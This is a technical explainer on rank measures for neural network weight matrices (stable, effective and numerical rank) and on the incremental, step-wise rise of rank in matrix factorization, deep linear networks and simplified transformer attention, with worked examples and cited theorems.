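A 200×200 matrix with five singular values of 10 and 195 of zero scores 5 on every measure defined so far. Adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation s = 0.05 to every entry creates a noise band that ends at 2 × √200 × 0.05 = 1.41, about a seventh of σ1. The noise raises a large singular value σ to about σ + ns²/σ, so the five learned values move only from 10 to about 10.05, with a scatter of roughly 0.1 among them.

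The clean matrix contributes 5 × 10² = 500 to the squared Frobenius norm and the noise contributes about 200 × 200 × 0.05² = 100, for a total of about 600. Dividing by 10² gives a stable rank of 6, but scatter in the singular values puts the largest near 10.17, so the stable rank is closer to 5.8.

Effective rank gives a very different result because it does not square the singular values. The 195 noise values average 0.59 and add up to about 116, while the five learned values add up to about 50. The noise therefore makes up 70% of the sum, although it makes up only 16% of the sum of squares. The entropy has three parts:

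- the split between learned and noise directions contributes 0.613
- the learned directions contribute 0.303 × ln 5 = 0.488
- the noise contributes 0.697 × ln 157 = 3.524, where 157 is the effective rank of the noise band on its own

The total is 4.625, and exp(4.625) is about 102. The same calculation with squared shares gives a squared-spectrum effective rank of about 12.8.

Numerical rank depends entirely on the threshold. Any absolute threshold between 1.5 and 9 gives a rank of 5. A relative threshold of 1% puts the cutoff near 0.1, inside the noise band, where only about 18 of the noise values fall below it, so the rank is 182. The energy-based rank is also unstable. The five learned directions hold 84% of the sum of squares, so the rank is 5 at θ = 0.8 but about 29 at θ = 0.9.

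The next table shows how the measures change with the noise level while the five learned directions stay the same. The values come from the large-matrix formulas, and those for individual random matrices differ slightly.

| Measure | No noise | s = 0.025 | s = 0.05 | s = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable rank | 5 | 5.2 | 5.8 | 8.3 |
| Squared-spectrum effective rank | 5 | 6.9 | 12.8 | 38 |
| Effective rank | 5 | 63 | 102 | 135 |
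| Numerical rank, threshold above the band | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Numerical rank, threshold 1% of σ1 | 5 | 164 | 182 | 191 |

Read from right to left, the table's columns correspond to a network losing its random initial weights without learning anything new, and effective rank falls from 135 to 5. Effective rank also falls if the learned directions become stronger. Because it is scale-invariant, doubling the five singular values to 20 while holding the noise at 0.05 has the same effect as halving the noise, lowering effective rank from 102 to 63. A fall in effective rank during training could therefore mean that the network discarded learned directions, lost noise, or strengthened existing directions.

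The choice between squared and unsquared shares also matters when a matrix is noisy. In the example with s = 0.05, the two versions differ by a factor of eight. *At-Grok Is Not Converged* (2026) measures grokking networks with the squared form and describes the two versions as capturing the same notion of spread, which is reasonable for a matrix with little noise.

### Growth that stable rank misses and losses it invents

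Stable rank is robust to noise because it gives little weight to weak directions, but for the same reason it rises slowly as a new direction grows. Suppose a matrix has one singular value of 10, and a second grows from 0 to 2 as the network learns another part of its task. The stable rank rises only from 1 to 1 + 4/100 = 1.04, which would be easy to overlook on a plot. The squared-spectrum effective rank rises to 1.18 and the effective rank to 1.57. A numerical rank with a 1% threshold rises from 1 to 2 as soon as the second value passes 0.1.

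Andriianov and colleagues preferred effective rank because stable rank can stay near 1 when a single singular value dominates many active directions. They trained language models with a form of weight decay that subtracts the same amount from each singular value, then deleted the weakest directions of each matrix. The models maintained their quality when the number of directions kept matched the effective rank, but quality fell sharply when fewer were kept. This supports using effective rank to count useful directions when training has already suppressed the weak ones. It would not work in the noise example, where 97 of the 102 directions kept would be noise.

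Stable rank can also fall when no singular value has shrunk. If one of five equal singular values doubles from 10 to 20, the stable rank drops from 5 to (400 + 4 × 100)/400 = 2, while the effective rank drops only to 4.8. Numerical rank with a relative threshold has the same weakness as stable rank, because its cutoff rises with σ1. At ε = 0.6, the cutoff rises from 6 to 12 and the numerical rank falls from 5 to 1.

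In Mehendale and Chopra's single-hidden-layer network, stable rank fell by nearly half between steps 20,000 and 100,000. They split the 128 directions of the network's first matrix into the strongest 65 and the remaining 63, and measured the size of each group as the square root of its summed squares. The strong group grew from 659 to 1,002, and the weak group from 316 to 344. The fall in stable rank therefore reflects the growth of the leading directions and is not evidence that the network lost any directions.

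### Readings of untrained matrices

The measures differ even before training. A square Gaussian matrix of width n, initialized with standard deviation s, has a squared Frobenius norm of about n²s² and a largest singular value of about 2√n·s, so its stable rank is about n²s²/(4ns²) = n/4. Its singular values roughly follow a quarter-circle distribution, which gives an effective rank of about 0.80n and a squared-spectrum effective rank of about 0.61n. None of the three depends on s. An orthogonal matrix has equal singular values, so all three measures equal n.

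For an m × n Gaussian matrix with m no larger than n, the stable rank is about m/(1 + √(m/n))². It rises from m/4 for a square matrix toward m as the matrix becomes wider, because the band of noise singular values narrows relative to its center. The first matrix in Mehendale and Chopra's single-hidden-layer network is 128×194, so its stable rank at the start should be about 39. They measured its initial effective rank as 114.6. At step 20,000, the network already answered every test sum correctly, but the matrix's stable rank was about 43 and its effective rank 114.4, both too close to the initial values to distinguish the network from an untrained one.

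The same final stable rank can also look like a much larger fall under one type of initialization than under another. Lee trained 512 five-layer networks on modular addition with AdamW, starting from orthogonal matrices. The stable rank started at 256 in the 256×256 layers and 113 in the 113×256 output layer. By step 4,000, the mean in these layers had fallen to about 6 or 7, because training had removed most of the random start. Gaussian matrices of the same shapes would have started near 64 and 41. If training had still ended in the same place, the fall in the square layers would have been about tenfold instead of about fortyfold. Giving the type of initialization and the starting value solves this problem, but reporting rank as a percentage of its initial value does not.

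Scale invariance causes a further difficulty when the initial weights are very small. A 100×100 Gaussian matrix with s = 0.001 is almost zero and produces almost no output, but its effective rank is about 80 and its stable rank about 25. When the network learns one direction of strength 5, the effective rank falls to about 2.8 and the stable rank to about 1, instead of rising. An absolute threshold of 0.1, well above the noise band's upper edge of 0.02, gives a more natural count, which rises from 0 to 1. Absolute thresholds are therefore useful for studying incremental learning from a small start, as long as the experimenter checks that growth in the overall scale does not explain the steps in the count.

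### Where to put the threshold

The upper edge of the noise band is a natural threshold, since a singular value clearly above it is unlikely to come from noise alone. In the 200×200 example, the edge is 1.41. This edge is exact only for infinitely large matrices, so a researcher would set the threshold slightly higher.

Weak learned directions can remain hidden below this edge. In a square matrix, a direction separates from the band only when its true strength exceeds √n·s, which is half the edge. This limit is 0.71 in the example, so a direction of strength 0.5 would leave no separate singular value, and no threshold could count it reliably. A direction of strength 2 would produce a singular value of about 2 + 0.5/2 = 2.25.

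The date at which a direction becomes visible therefore depends on the noise as well as on learning. Park and colleagues analyze a linear network that learns a target with a single direction of strength 1. With step size η, the learned part has strength 1 − (1 − η)^t after t steps, while the random part shrinks to (1 − η)^t of its initial size. For a square matrix, their condition for separation reduces to

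1 − (1 − η)^t > (1 − η)^t · √n·s

With η = 0.01 and √n·s = 1, the direction separates at step 69, when it has reached half its final strength. If the initial weights are ten times smaller, it separates at step 10, at a tenth of its final strength. The learned part grows at the same rate in both runs. A researcher who dated learning by the jump in numerical rank would wrongly conclude that one network learned the direction in about a seventh of the steps.

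Gavish and Donoho derived a higher threshold for a different purpose, which was to recover a low-rank matrix from a noisy copy with the smallest mean squared error. For a large square matrix, the best cutoff for singular values is (4/√3)√n·s, or about 2.31√n·s, which is 1.63 in the example. A direction observed between 1.41 and 1.63 (a true strength between 0.71 and 1.22) is real, but its estimated orientation is so noisy that including it makes the reconstruction worse. The rule can therefore outperform keeping the correct number of directions. Its error for a matrix of rank r is at most about 3nrs², compared with 5nrs² for a method that is given r in advance.

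The coefficient that multiplies √n·s, where n is the longer side, depends on the matrix's shape. It is 1.76 for a matrix four times as wide as it is tall, such as the 128×512 matrices in many grokking transformers. When the noise level is unknown, Gavish and Donoho set the threshold for a square matrix at 2.858 times the median singular value. The median in the example is about 0.58, which gives a threshold of 1.66, close to the 1.63 calculated from the known noise.

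Both rules assume independent noise of equal size in every entry and a small number of learned directions, which is only partly true of a trained weight matrix. Weight decay shrinks the random initial weights, so an edge calculated from the initialization soon becomes too high. In the transformers of Mehendale and Chopra, 4,000 steps of decay would shrink the initial weights and the edge to about 2% of their starting values. The median rule adjusts to the shrinking noise, but it fails once learned directions make up more than half of the spectrum, because the median then comes from a learned direction.

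Martin and Mahoney fitted the Marchenko–Pastur band to the spectra of trained networks. Their "MP soft rank" is the square of the fitted band's upper edge divided by the square of the largest singular value. It is near 1 for a purely random matrix and approaches 0 as learned directions grow far beyond the noise, so it measures the relative size of the noise rather than the number of directions. It also depends on how the researcher fits the band. Martin and Mahoney sorted spectra into a sequence from random-like, through a band with a few separate spikes, to heavy-tailed, in which the singular values thin out gradually over a wide range. A heavy-tailed spectrum has no clear edge, so any threshold placed in it is partly arbitrary.

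### How far small changes can move each measure

Ipsen and Saibaba give a bound on how much stable rank can change when a matrix A becomes A + E. Let sr stand for stable rank, let δ be the spectral norm of E divided by that of A, and let q be the exact rank of E. If δ is below 1, then

(√sr(A) − δ√q)/(1 + δ) ≤ √sr(A + E) ≤ (√sr(A) + δ√q)/(1 − δ)

The bound is tight enough to be useful for small changes. If a matrix with 128 directions has a stable rank of 40 and δ is 0.001, the new stable rank must lie between 39.8 and 40.2. A disturbance of that size could not cause a drop from 40 to 35 between two checkpoints.

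The bound is loose for the larger noise in the 200×200 example. With δ at 0.141 and q at 200, it allows any stable rank from 1 to 24, while the actual value is about 5.8. The bound covers the worst case, in which all 200 directions of E are as strong as its strongest and all of them add to the learned directions. An intermediate step in the proof uses the Frobenius norm of E instead, which narrows the range to 1.2–14. Random noise is mostly perpendicular to the learned directions, so the sums of squares add.

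Effective rank is much more sensitive to small changes when many singular values are zero. The entropy term −p ln p rises steeply from zero, so a singular value that makes up 0.0002 of the total adds more than eight times that amount to the entropy. If the 195 zero singular values in the clean example all rise to 0.01, a thousandth of σ1, the effective rank rises from 5 to 6.7, while the stable rank rises by only 0.0002.

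Boutsikas, Drineas and Ipsen (2023), in *Small singular values can increase in lower precision*, found that rounding a matrix from double to single precision can raise its smallest singular value from about 10⁻¹⁶ to about 10⁻⁸ while hardly affecting the large ones. For matrices with more rows than columns, they proved a lower bound on the increase when a gap separates the small singular values from the rest. The increase comes partly from rounding error that is perpendicular to every output the original matrix could produce. This error lengthens the weak outputs and cannot cancel them.

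Researchers often save checkpoints in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits, so the rounding error is typically about 0.15% of an entry's size. If the errors behave like independent noise, they add small singular values, up to about 0.005, to the clean 200×200 matrix with five singular values of 10. The effective rank then rises from 5 to about 5.4, and the stable rank changes by less than 0.001. The numerical rank jumps from 5 to about 187 because most of the added singular values exceed NumPy's default threshold for single precision, which is about 0.00024 here.

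The number format used for the calculation also matters. If a matrix saved in single precision is converted to double before the measurement, the default threshold drops to about 4 × 10⁻¹³, far below the rounding error already stored in the matrix, so the numerical rank would be close to 200. Rounding matters much less when ordinary noise remains. In the example with s = 0.05, the noise is about 300 times larger than the bfloat16 error. The risk of rounding distorting the rank is greatest late in training, when weight decay may have reduced the weak directions to a thousandth of σ1 or less.

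### Which measure to use for which question

The choice of measure depends on what the researcher wants to learn from the matrix. For each measure, its value on an untrained matrix of the same shape and initialization is a useful baseline.

| Question | Measure to trust | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Do a few directions dominate the matrix? | Stable rank | Falls when σ1 grows, even if nothing else weakens |
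| Is the matrix losing its weak directions, including its random start? | Effective rank | Cannot separate learned directions from noise |
| Over how many directions is most of the squared strength spread? | Squared-spectrum effective rank | Still inflated by strong noise: 12.8 for five learned directions |
| How many directions stand out from the noise? | Numerical rank with a threshold just above the noise band | Needs a current estimate of the noise and misses weak learned directions |
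| Which directions are worth keeping in a low-rank reconstruction? | Numerical rank with the Gavish–Donoho threshold | Assumes independent, equal noise and few learned directions |
| Has a new component appeared after a start near zero? | Numerical rank with an absolute threshold above the initial noise | Also changes when the whole matrix grows or shrinks |
| Is the matrix low-rank up to rounding error? | Numerical rank with a threshold matched to the precision in which the matrix was saved | Converting between formats can change the count from 5 to nearly 200 |

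## Why rank rises in steps from a small initialization

Rank rises in steps when strong components of the target grow so much faster than weak ones that each is fully learned before the next becomes visible. The simplest model with this behaviour is matrix factorization, in which training adjusts matrices until their product matches a target matrix. The model has no nonlinear functions or weight decay, and its equations can be solved exactly.

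### One equation for each singular value

Let the target Y be a symmetric matrix with no negative eigenvalues, so that its eigenvalues are also its singular values. The learned matrix is W = UUᵀ, where U is a square matrix of adjustable weights. This is a two-layer linear network whose second layer is the transpose of its first. Min and Vidal (2025), in *Understanding Incremental Learning with Closed-form Solution to Gradient Flow*, take the loss to be a quarter of the squared Frobenius norm of Y − W. They study gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, in which the time t corresponds to the number of steps multiplied by the step size. The weights follow

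dU/dt = (Y − UUᵀ)U

and the product rule then gives the equation for the learned matrix:

dW/dt = YW + WY − 2W²

Suppose that U starts as √α times the identity matrix, so that W starts as α times the identity. The number α is the initialization scale. In the axes that make Y diagonal, W starts diagonal and stays so, because the right-hand side is diagonal too. Each singular value s of W therefore changes independently of the others:

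ds/dt = 2s(σ − s)

Here σ is the target's singular value in the same direction, and σ − s is the remaining error. The factor s comes from the factorization, because a small change in either copy of U hardly affects their product when both are near zero. While s is small, it grows exponentially at a rate of about 2σ, so it doubles in half the time in a direction where σ is twice as large.

The equation becomes easy to solve in terms of z = s/(σ − s), the ratio of what the network has learned to what remains. This ratio satisfies dz/dt = 2σz, so it grows exponentially throughout training. It starts at α/(σ − α) and equals 1 when s is halfway to its target, which happens at

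t = ln(σ/α − 1)/(2σ)

Converting z back to s gives a logistic curve, the S-shaped curve that also describes a population growing towards a limit:

s(t) = σ / (1 + (σ/α − 1)e^(−2σt))

During the rise from 10% to 90% of the target, z grows from 1/9 to 9, a factor of 81. The rise therefore takes ln 81/(2σ), or about 2.2/σ, which does not depend on α. A smaller initialization delays the start of each rise without changing how long it takes.

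### The steps for targets 10, 5, 2 and 1

The table applies these formulas to a target with singular values 10, 5, 2 and 1.

| Target σ | Halfway, α = 10⁻⁶ | 10–90% rise, α = 10⁻⁶ | Halfway, α = 0.1 | 10–90% rise, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.70–0.92 | 0.23 | 0.12–0.34 |
| 5 | 1.54 | 1.32–1.76 | 0.39 | 0.17–0.61 |
| 2 | 3.63 | 3.08–4.18 | 0.74 | 0.19–1.29 |
| 1 | 6.91 | 5.81–8.01 | 1.10 | 0–2.20 |

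With α = 10⁻⁶, no two rises overlap, and the squared error (the squared Frobenius norm of Y − W) falls in steps from 130 to 30, 5, 1 and 0. With α = 0.1, the weakest direction is already rising at the start and is still rising after the other three have finished, so the error falls without plateaus.

Making α ten times smaller delays each halfway point by about 1.15/σ, which is 0.12 for the strongest direction and 1.15 for the weakest. The gaps between steps therefore grow only with the logarithm of 1/α. In this example, all four rises separate once α is below about 0.0007. Directions with similar singular values need a far smaller α to separate. For singular values of 10 and 9, α would have to be below about 3 × 10⁻¹⁸, so at any practical scale their rises would look like a single step. Two equal singular values rise together at every scale.

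The data determine the order of the steps and their maximum number, which is the number of distinct nonzero singular values. The initialization determines how far apart the steps are, and therefore whether they are visible. The halfway points in the table come in the same order at both scales, so a smooth curve is not evidence that a network learned everything at once.

The order in which directions are learned also depends on their starting at roughly the same size. At α = 10⁻⁶, the direction of strength 5 would have to start about 1,600 times larger than the direction of strength 10 to reach its halfway point first. The order can also depend on the training rule. *Incremental Learning in Mirror Flows* (2026) compares gradient flow on UUᵀ with a mirror flow, which updates the matrix W directly but measures the size of a change differently. From a start near zero, both raise the rank one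 step at a time, but the order and pacing of the steps can differ.

### What each measure would plot

The next table shows the learned matrix W at several times in the run with α = 10⁻⁶. The last four times fall between steps or after the final step.

| Quantity | t = 0 | t = 0.3 | t = 1.1 | t = 2.4 | t = 5 | t = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 130 | 130 | 29.4 | 4.9 | 0.96 | 0 |
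| Numerical rank, absolute threshold 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Numerical rank, threshold 1% of σ1 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Effective rank | 4 | 1.30 | 1.04 | 1.90 | 2.54 | 2.97 |
| Squared-spectrum effective rank | 4 | 1.02 | 1.00 | 1.65 | 1.86 | 1.94 |
| Stable rank | 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 1.29 | 1.30 |

Only numerical rank with an absolute threshold climbs from 0 to 4. The scale-free measures start at 4 because all four singular values are equal, though tiny, and then fall before the network has learned much. At t = 0.3, the largest singular value is only 0.0004 and the squared error has dropped by less than 0.01%, but the effective rank has already fallen from 4 to 1.30. This early fall is larger than the later climb that reflects learning.

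Stable rank barely changes during the later steps. Its curve would appear to fall once and then stay nearly flat on an axis that includes the initial value of 4.

A threshold count can rise in steps even without separate learning stages, because it only changes by whole numbers. With an initialization scale of α = 0.1, the number of singular values above 0.5 rises from 0 to 4 one at a time, at times 0.08, 0.17, 0.46 and 1.10, even though the loss has no plateaus. Effective rank distinguishes staged from smooth learning more clearly. At α = 0.1 it falls to about 1.87 and then climbs smoothly to 2.97, whereas at α = 10⁻⁶ it levels off after each step.

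These readings are for the product W. The singular values of the weight matrix U are the square roots of those of W, so at the end of training they are 3.16, 2.24, 1.41 and 1. U then has an effective rank of 3.66 and a stable rank of 1.8, compared with 2.97 and 1.30 for W. The squared-spectrum effective rank of U equals the effective rank of W.

A realistic target also has many directions with nothing to learn. When σ = 0, the equation becomes ds/dt = −2s², so s decays slowly, as α/(1 + 2αt). Suppose the target is a 100×100 matrix with the same four nonzero singular values. Starting from α = 10⁻⁶, the other 96 directions stay negligible, and the effective rank falls from 100 to about 1 and then rises to 2.97. Starting from α = 0.1, each of the 96 still has a strength of 0.029 at t = 12. Together they raise the effective rank to 7.1, although the network has learned only four directions.

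Experiments with incomplete data show similar steps. Kwon, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Compression of Overparameterized Deep Models through Low-Dimensional Learning Dynamics*, trained a deep linear network to complete a rank-10 matrix from some of its entries. Starting from small orthogonal weights, the network fitted the singular values one at a time. *Gradient Descent for Deep Matrix Factorization* (2020) reports that a measure it calls effective rank rises through a series of plateaus after a short initial phase.

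### Starts that do not line up with the target

The identity start is convenient because it has no preferred directions. A random start does, and they generally differ from the target's, so the equation no longer splits into one part for each singular value. Min and Vidal use an exact solution that still applies. When Y is invertible and W0 is the starting value of W, the solution is

W(t) = e^(Yt) W0 (I + Y⁻¹(e^(2Yt) − I)W0)⁻¹ e^(Yt)

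The outer factors amplify strong target directions more than weak ones, and the inverse in the middle stops the growth at the target. For a single direction, the formula reduces to the logistic curve.

From this solution, Min and Vidal prove that the learned matrix W approximates the target Y at rank 1, then rank 2, and so on. For each rank k, they calculate a time window in which W stays within a chosen error of the best rank-k approximation to Y. In the worked example, with α = 10⁻⁶ and an allowed error of 0.5 in the spectral norm, their formula for an aligned start guarantees a good rank-1 approximation from t = 0.96 to 1.31, rank 2 from 1.91 to 3.28, rank 3 from 4.78 to 6.56, and rank 4 from 9.56 onwards. For that error, the guarantee requires α to be below about 0.001.

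The theorem for general starts has the same form but stricter constants, which depend on how large or small the starting matrix W0 is in different directions. It assumes that the target is symmetric with no negative eigenvalues, its nonzero singular values are distinct, and W0 is invertible. Invertibility requires U to have at least as many columns as rows. For random weights, the result holds with high probability if W0 is unlikely to be nearly singular. Min and Vidal leave the case of two separate factors, W = W2W1, to future work.

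### When the loss reveals only part of the target

The logistic equation assumes that the loss measures the error in every entry of W. In matrix completion, the loss measures the error only in the known entries, so the target's singular values cannot determine the pace of learning. *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization* (Li, Luo and Lyu, 2020) explains why rank can still rise one step at a time.

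The argument starts near W = 0, where any smooth loss is approximately linear in W. Let Q be the negative gradient of the loss with respect to W at W = 0. The weights then follow dU/dt = QU, and each component of U along an eigenvector of Q grows exponentially at a rate given by the eigenvalue, so the leading component soon becomes much larger than the rest. This is a continuous form of power iteration, which finds the strongest direction of a matrix by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the matrix. If the initialization is small enough, the leading component dominates before W grows too large for the linear approximation, so W is nearly rank 1 when it first grows noticeably away from zero.

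Li and colleagues compare gradient flow with an algorithm that they call greedy low-rank learning:

1. Start with a tiny rank-1 matrix in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, and run gradient descent on it until it stops.
2. If the result does not minimize the loss over all allowed matrices, add a tiny new component in the direction that now lowers the loss fastest.
3. Run gradient descent again with a rank limit of 2, and continue in this way until no new direction lowers the loss.

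They prove that as the starting weights shrink to zero, the first phase of gradient flow converges to the first phase of this algorithm. The theorem covers smooth convex losses and symmetric W, and requires the largest eigenvalue of Q to be positive and larger than the second. The starting matrix must also have a component along the leading direction that does not vanish relative to its total size. If the loss is also analytic, as polynomials are, and the greedy path stays bounded and ends at a rank-1 matrix that minimizes the loss, then gradient flow ends at the same matrix.

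For later phases, the result depends on gradient flow approaching each stopping point with some component along the next direction of escape. Li and colleagues expect this to hold except in special cases but do not prove it. In experiments, they recovered a 20×20 matrix of rank 3 from 30% of its entries. Over 20 random seeds, gradient descent followed the greedy path more closely as the starting weights were made smaller.

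The result also distinguishes low rank from small weights. An earlier conjecture was that gradient flow from a tiny initialization finds the solution with the smallest nuclear norm, which is the sum of the singular values. Li and colleagues refute it with a 4×4 matrix whose known entries are all 1 or 100. Gradient flow reaches a rank-1 solution with a nuclear norm of 20,002, even though the smallest possible norm is 400, at a rank-2 solution.

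### Why more factors make sharper steps

Arora, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*, derived how each singular value of a product of N matrices moves under gradient flow:

ds/dt = N · s^(2 − 2/N) · g

Here g is the rate at which the loss falls as the matrix moves in the direction uvᵀ, where u and v are the current singular directions. It equals minus the inner product of the loss gradient with uvᵀ. If the loss is half the squared error over all entries and u and v match the target's singular directions, then g = σ − s, and N = 2 gives the logistic equation again.

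The steps do not come from the data alone, since they disappear when N = 1. The equation then becomes ds/dt = σ − s, so every direction that starts at zero is halfway to its target at t = ln 2 ≈ 0.69, regardless of its strength. In the example, the effective rank is 2.97 as soon as training begins, because the four singular values always have the same ratios as in the target.

With three factors (N = 3), the factor 3s^(4/3) is even smaller near zero, and the delays become much longer. From α = 10⁻⁶, the singular values 10, 5, 2 and 1 reach their halfway points at times of about 10, 20, 50 and 99. The weakest direction still rises from 10% to 90% in about 2.0, compared with 2.2 for two factors. When the strongest direction is halfway, the second strongest has reached 0.0032 with two factors but only 0.000008 with three.

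Li and colleagues prove a more general version of this contrast for the first phase, starting from a multiple of the identity. The strength of the other directions stays of order α with three or more factors, but is of order α^(1 − μ2/μ1) with two, where μ1 and μ2 are the two largest eigenvalues of Q. In the example, μ2/μ1 = 1/2, which gives order √α. Their results also suggest little benefit from using many more than three factors.

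With more factors, rank can rise in steps from larger initial weights. *The Implicit Bias of Depth* (2019) finds that a two-factor model needs an exponentially small initialization for incremental learning, whereas deeper models need only a polynomially small one. For two singular values with targets 10 and 9 to rise without overlapping, the initial singular values of the product must be below about 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ with two factors and about 0.001 with three. The singular values of each weight matrix would then be about 2 × 10⁻⁹ and 0.1, and only 0.1 is a practical size.

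Arora and colleagues completed a 100×100 matrix of rank 5 from 2,000 known entries, and a 943×1,682 table of film ratings from 10,000 known entries. In both tasks, writing the matrix as a product of more factors made its singular values change more slowly while they were small and faster once they were large. In related tests with few known entries, gradient descent found solutions with lower effective rank than the solution with the smallest nuclear norm, especially with three or more factors. Shrinking the initial weights strengthened this tendency with two factors but made no visible difference with three or four.

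The formula for ds/dt assumes that the layers start balanced, meaning that W_{j+1}ᵀW_{j+1} = W_jW_jᵀ for each pair of consecutive matrices. *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* (2026) notes that random Gaussian weights do not satisfy this condition, and *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) states that there is no reason to expect it in standard networks with practical initializations. In linear networks, a small initialization largely removes the problem because gradient flow keeps the difference between the two sides constant, so a tiny initial imbalance stays tiny while the weights grow. With large random initial weights, the imbalance remains important and the formula may not apply.

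### Plateaus as visits to saddles

In the worked example, training pauses wherever each singular value is either 0 or equal to its target, because then every ds/dt is zero. The four directions give 16 such combinations. The one with all four learned is the minimum, and the other 15 are saddles, where the gradient is zero but the loss can still fall in some direction. From a small, even start, training passes close to four of these saddles in order: nothing learned, then only the 10, then the 10 and 5, and then the 10, 5 and 2. The loss plateaus near each one while the next singular value grows from almost nothing.

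Jacot, Ged and colleagues (2021), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks*, extended this picture to networks with any number of layers, any differentiable convex loss on the product matrix, and random Gaussian weights. They fix the width and take the limit as the starting weights shrink to zero. Their theorem covers the first move, from the saddle at zero to a saddle where every weight matrix has rank 1. During this move, the wide network behaves like a network with one unit per hidden layer, up to a rotation of the hidden units. The theorem assumes that the loss gradient at zero has a single largest singular value, but does not require balanced layers. It holds with probability 1 for up to three layers and with probability at least 1/2 for more.

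The remaining moves, through saddles of rank 2, 3 and so on, are a conjecture. With up to three layers, a random start almost surely avoids the special directions from which training could not escape the first saddle, but the proof does not rule out that training approaches the second saddle along such a direction. With more than two layers, the loss also has a different shape around the later saddles, so the analysis of the first saddle does not apply to them. Jacot and colleagues support the conjecture with a four-layer network of width 100 that completed a 10×10 matrix of rank 3 and showed three plateaus.

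The time needed to leave the first saddle grows like ln(1/a) for two layers and like a^(−(L − 2)) for L > 2 layers, where a is the initial scale of the individual weights. Making the initial weights ten times smaller therefore makes the first plateau about ten times longer with three layers, but adds only a constant amount of time with two.

Partial results exist for other models. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Diagonal Linear Networks* (2023) describes jumps between saddles in networks whose layers only rescale each input coordinate. *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026) proves a limit theorem for two-layer linear networks as the initialization shrinks and interprets it as saddle-to-saddle learning. According to *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025), formal results also exist for two-layer nonlinear networks on specific training data, but establishing these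 dynamics throughout training remains an open problem, especially for deeper networks.

### What a large initialization changes

In the two-factor example with α = 20, every singular value starts above all four targets and shrinks towards its own. The effective rank falls from 4 to 2.97 without ever rising, because the singular values of the weaker directions shrink more. A researcher could mistake this fall for a loss of learned directions, although the network is learning the same four singular values as before.

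Large weights can also remove the differences in speed. For two separate layers, with half the squared error as the loss, the learned map W = W2W1 follows

dW/dt = W2W2ᵀ(Y − W) + (Y − W)W1ᵀW1

When the weights start small, W2W2ᵀ and W1ᵀW1 are largest in the directions the network has already begun to learn, so those directions grow fastest. In a very wide network with large random weights, both matrices are close to a multiple of the identity and barely change during training. The error in every direction then shrinks at the same rate, as it would with a single matrix.

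Jacot and colleagues locate the change by setting the variance of each weight to w^(−γ), where w is the width. A wide network starts close to a global minimum and far from any saddle when γ is below 1, and close to a saddle and far from any minimum when γ is above 1. At a width of 100, the weights have a standard deviation of 0.1 at the boundary γ = 1 and 0.01 at γ = 2. As the width grows, the plateaus disappear for γ below 1, stay roughly the same length at γ = 1 and lengthen for γ above 1.

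The initialization affects the final solution as well as the path to it. Jacot and colleagues trained networks on 20% of the entries of a 30×30 matrix of rank 1. Networks that started with large weights reached solutions of almost full rank, with test error similar to or worse than that of predicting zero everywhere. When the initial weights were small, the test error approached zero. The single-matrix case explains why large weights failed. The loss has no gradient with respect to an unknown entry of W, so gradient descent on W itself would leave that entry at its random starting value.

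Learning can also proceed in steps from a fairly large initialization. In *Gradient descent in matrix factorization*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) approximated a 4,000×4,000 target with leading eigenvalues of 1, 0.5 and 0.3 by XXᵀ, where X has only two columns. The starting X had a norm of about 0.5, which does not shrink as the matrix gets larger. The error curve still had flat and steep segments, and X fit the leading direction first. They report that an earlier theorem would allow a starting scale of at most about 10⁻²⁷⁰ for a target like this, so incremental learning occurs far outside the range that the theorem covers.

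Chen and colleagues prove that the leading directions converge in order when the top eigenvalues are distinct, but they do not bound the waiting time between directions. In their setting, unlike that of Jacot and colleagues, X has two columns and 4,000 rows, so its random weights are spread thinly over 4,000 directions. The starting XXᵀ has singular values of about 0.25, but its average strength along any one target direction is only 0.25 × 2/4,000, or 0.000125. A start can therefore be large in norm but small in the directions the network has to learn.

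## Rank curves in transformers and other nonlinear networks

In a nonlinear network, the weight matrices do not multiply into a single learned map, so the equations for deep linear networks do not describe the network as a whole. But some pairs of matrices inside a transformer do multiply directly, and their rank might still rise in steps.

A transformer represents its input as a sequence of vectors called tokens, which stand for pieces of text or patches of an image. Its attention heads pass information between them. If the tokens are the rows of a matrix X, a head computes

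softmax(X WK WQᵀ Xᵀ) X WV WOᵀ

The softmax turns each row of scores into positive numbers that add up to one. The product WKWQᵀ therefore controls how much each token draws on the others, and WVWOᵀ controls what it receives from them. No nonlinear function separates the two matrices in either product.

### A staircase theorem for simplified attention

Boix-Adserà, Littwin and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn through gradual rank increase*, proved that rank grows in stages when all four attention matrices are diagonal and start very small. Each diagonal entry of a product is then a product of two numbers, ui and vi. Under gradient flow they follow

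dui/dt = gi vi and dvi/dt = gi ui

where gi is the rate at which the loss falls as uivi increases. Adding the equations shows that ui + vi grows at the rate gi. While all the weights are tiny, gi barely changes, so the growth is exponential. If gi is negative, ui − vi grows instead and the product becomes negative.

In a transformer, learning one component can change the growth rate of another, unlike in the linear example with an aligned start, where each component grew independently. The initial growth rates therefore do not fix the order or timing of the later stages. Suppose the weights start at α = 10⁻⁴ and two components grow at rates of 2 and 1. The first reaches a size of about 1 at time ln(10⁴)/2 = 4.6, when the second is only 0.01. If learning the first component raises the second's rate from 1 to 3, the second needs another 1.5 units of time to reach the same size. If the rate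 instead drops to 0.1, it needs another 46.

The theorem applies in the limit as α shrinks to zero. The loss stays on a plateau for a time proportional to ln(1/α), then changes over a period that does not lengthen as α shrinks. Each such change raises the rank of at most one product in one head, by at most one.

The proof assumes that no two components reach visible size at the same moment, that each plateau lies at a strict local minimum for the components already in use, and that small disturbances do not change where training goes next. Boix-Adserà and colleagues checked these assumptions on a single diagonal head that learned to imitate another from 1,000 random sequences. Stages were already visible at α = 0.01 and became sharper as α shrank to 10⁻³². When they disturbed the weights during a plateau, training returned the weights to nearly the same values.

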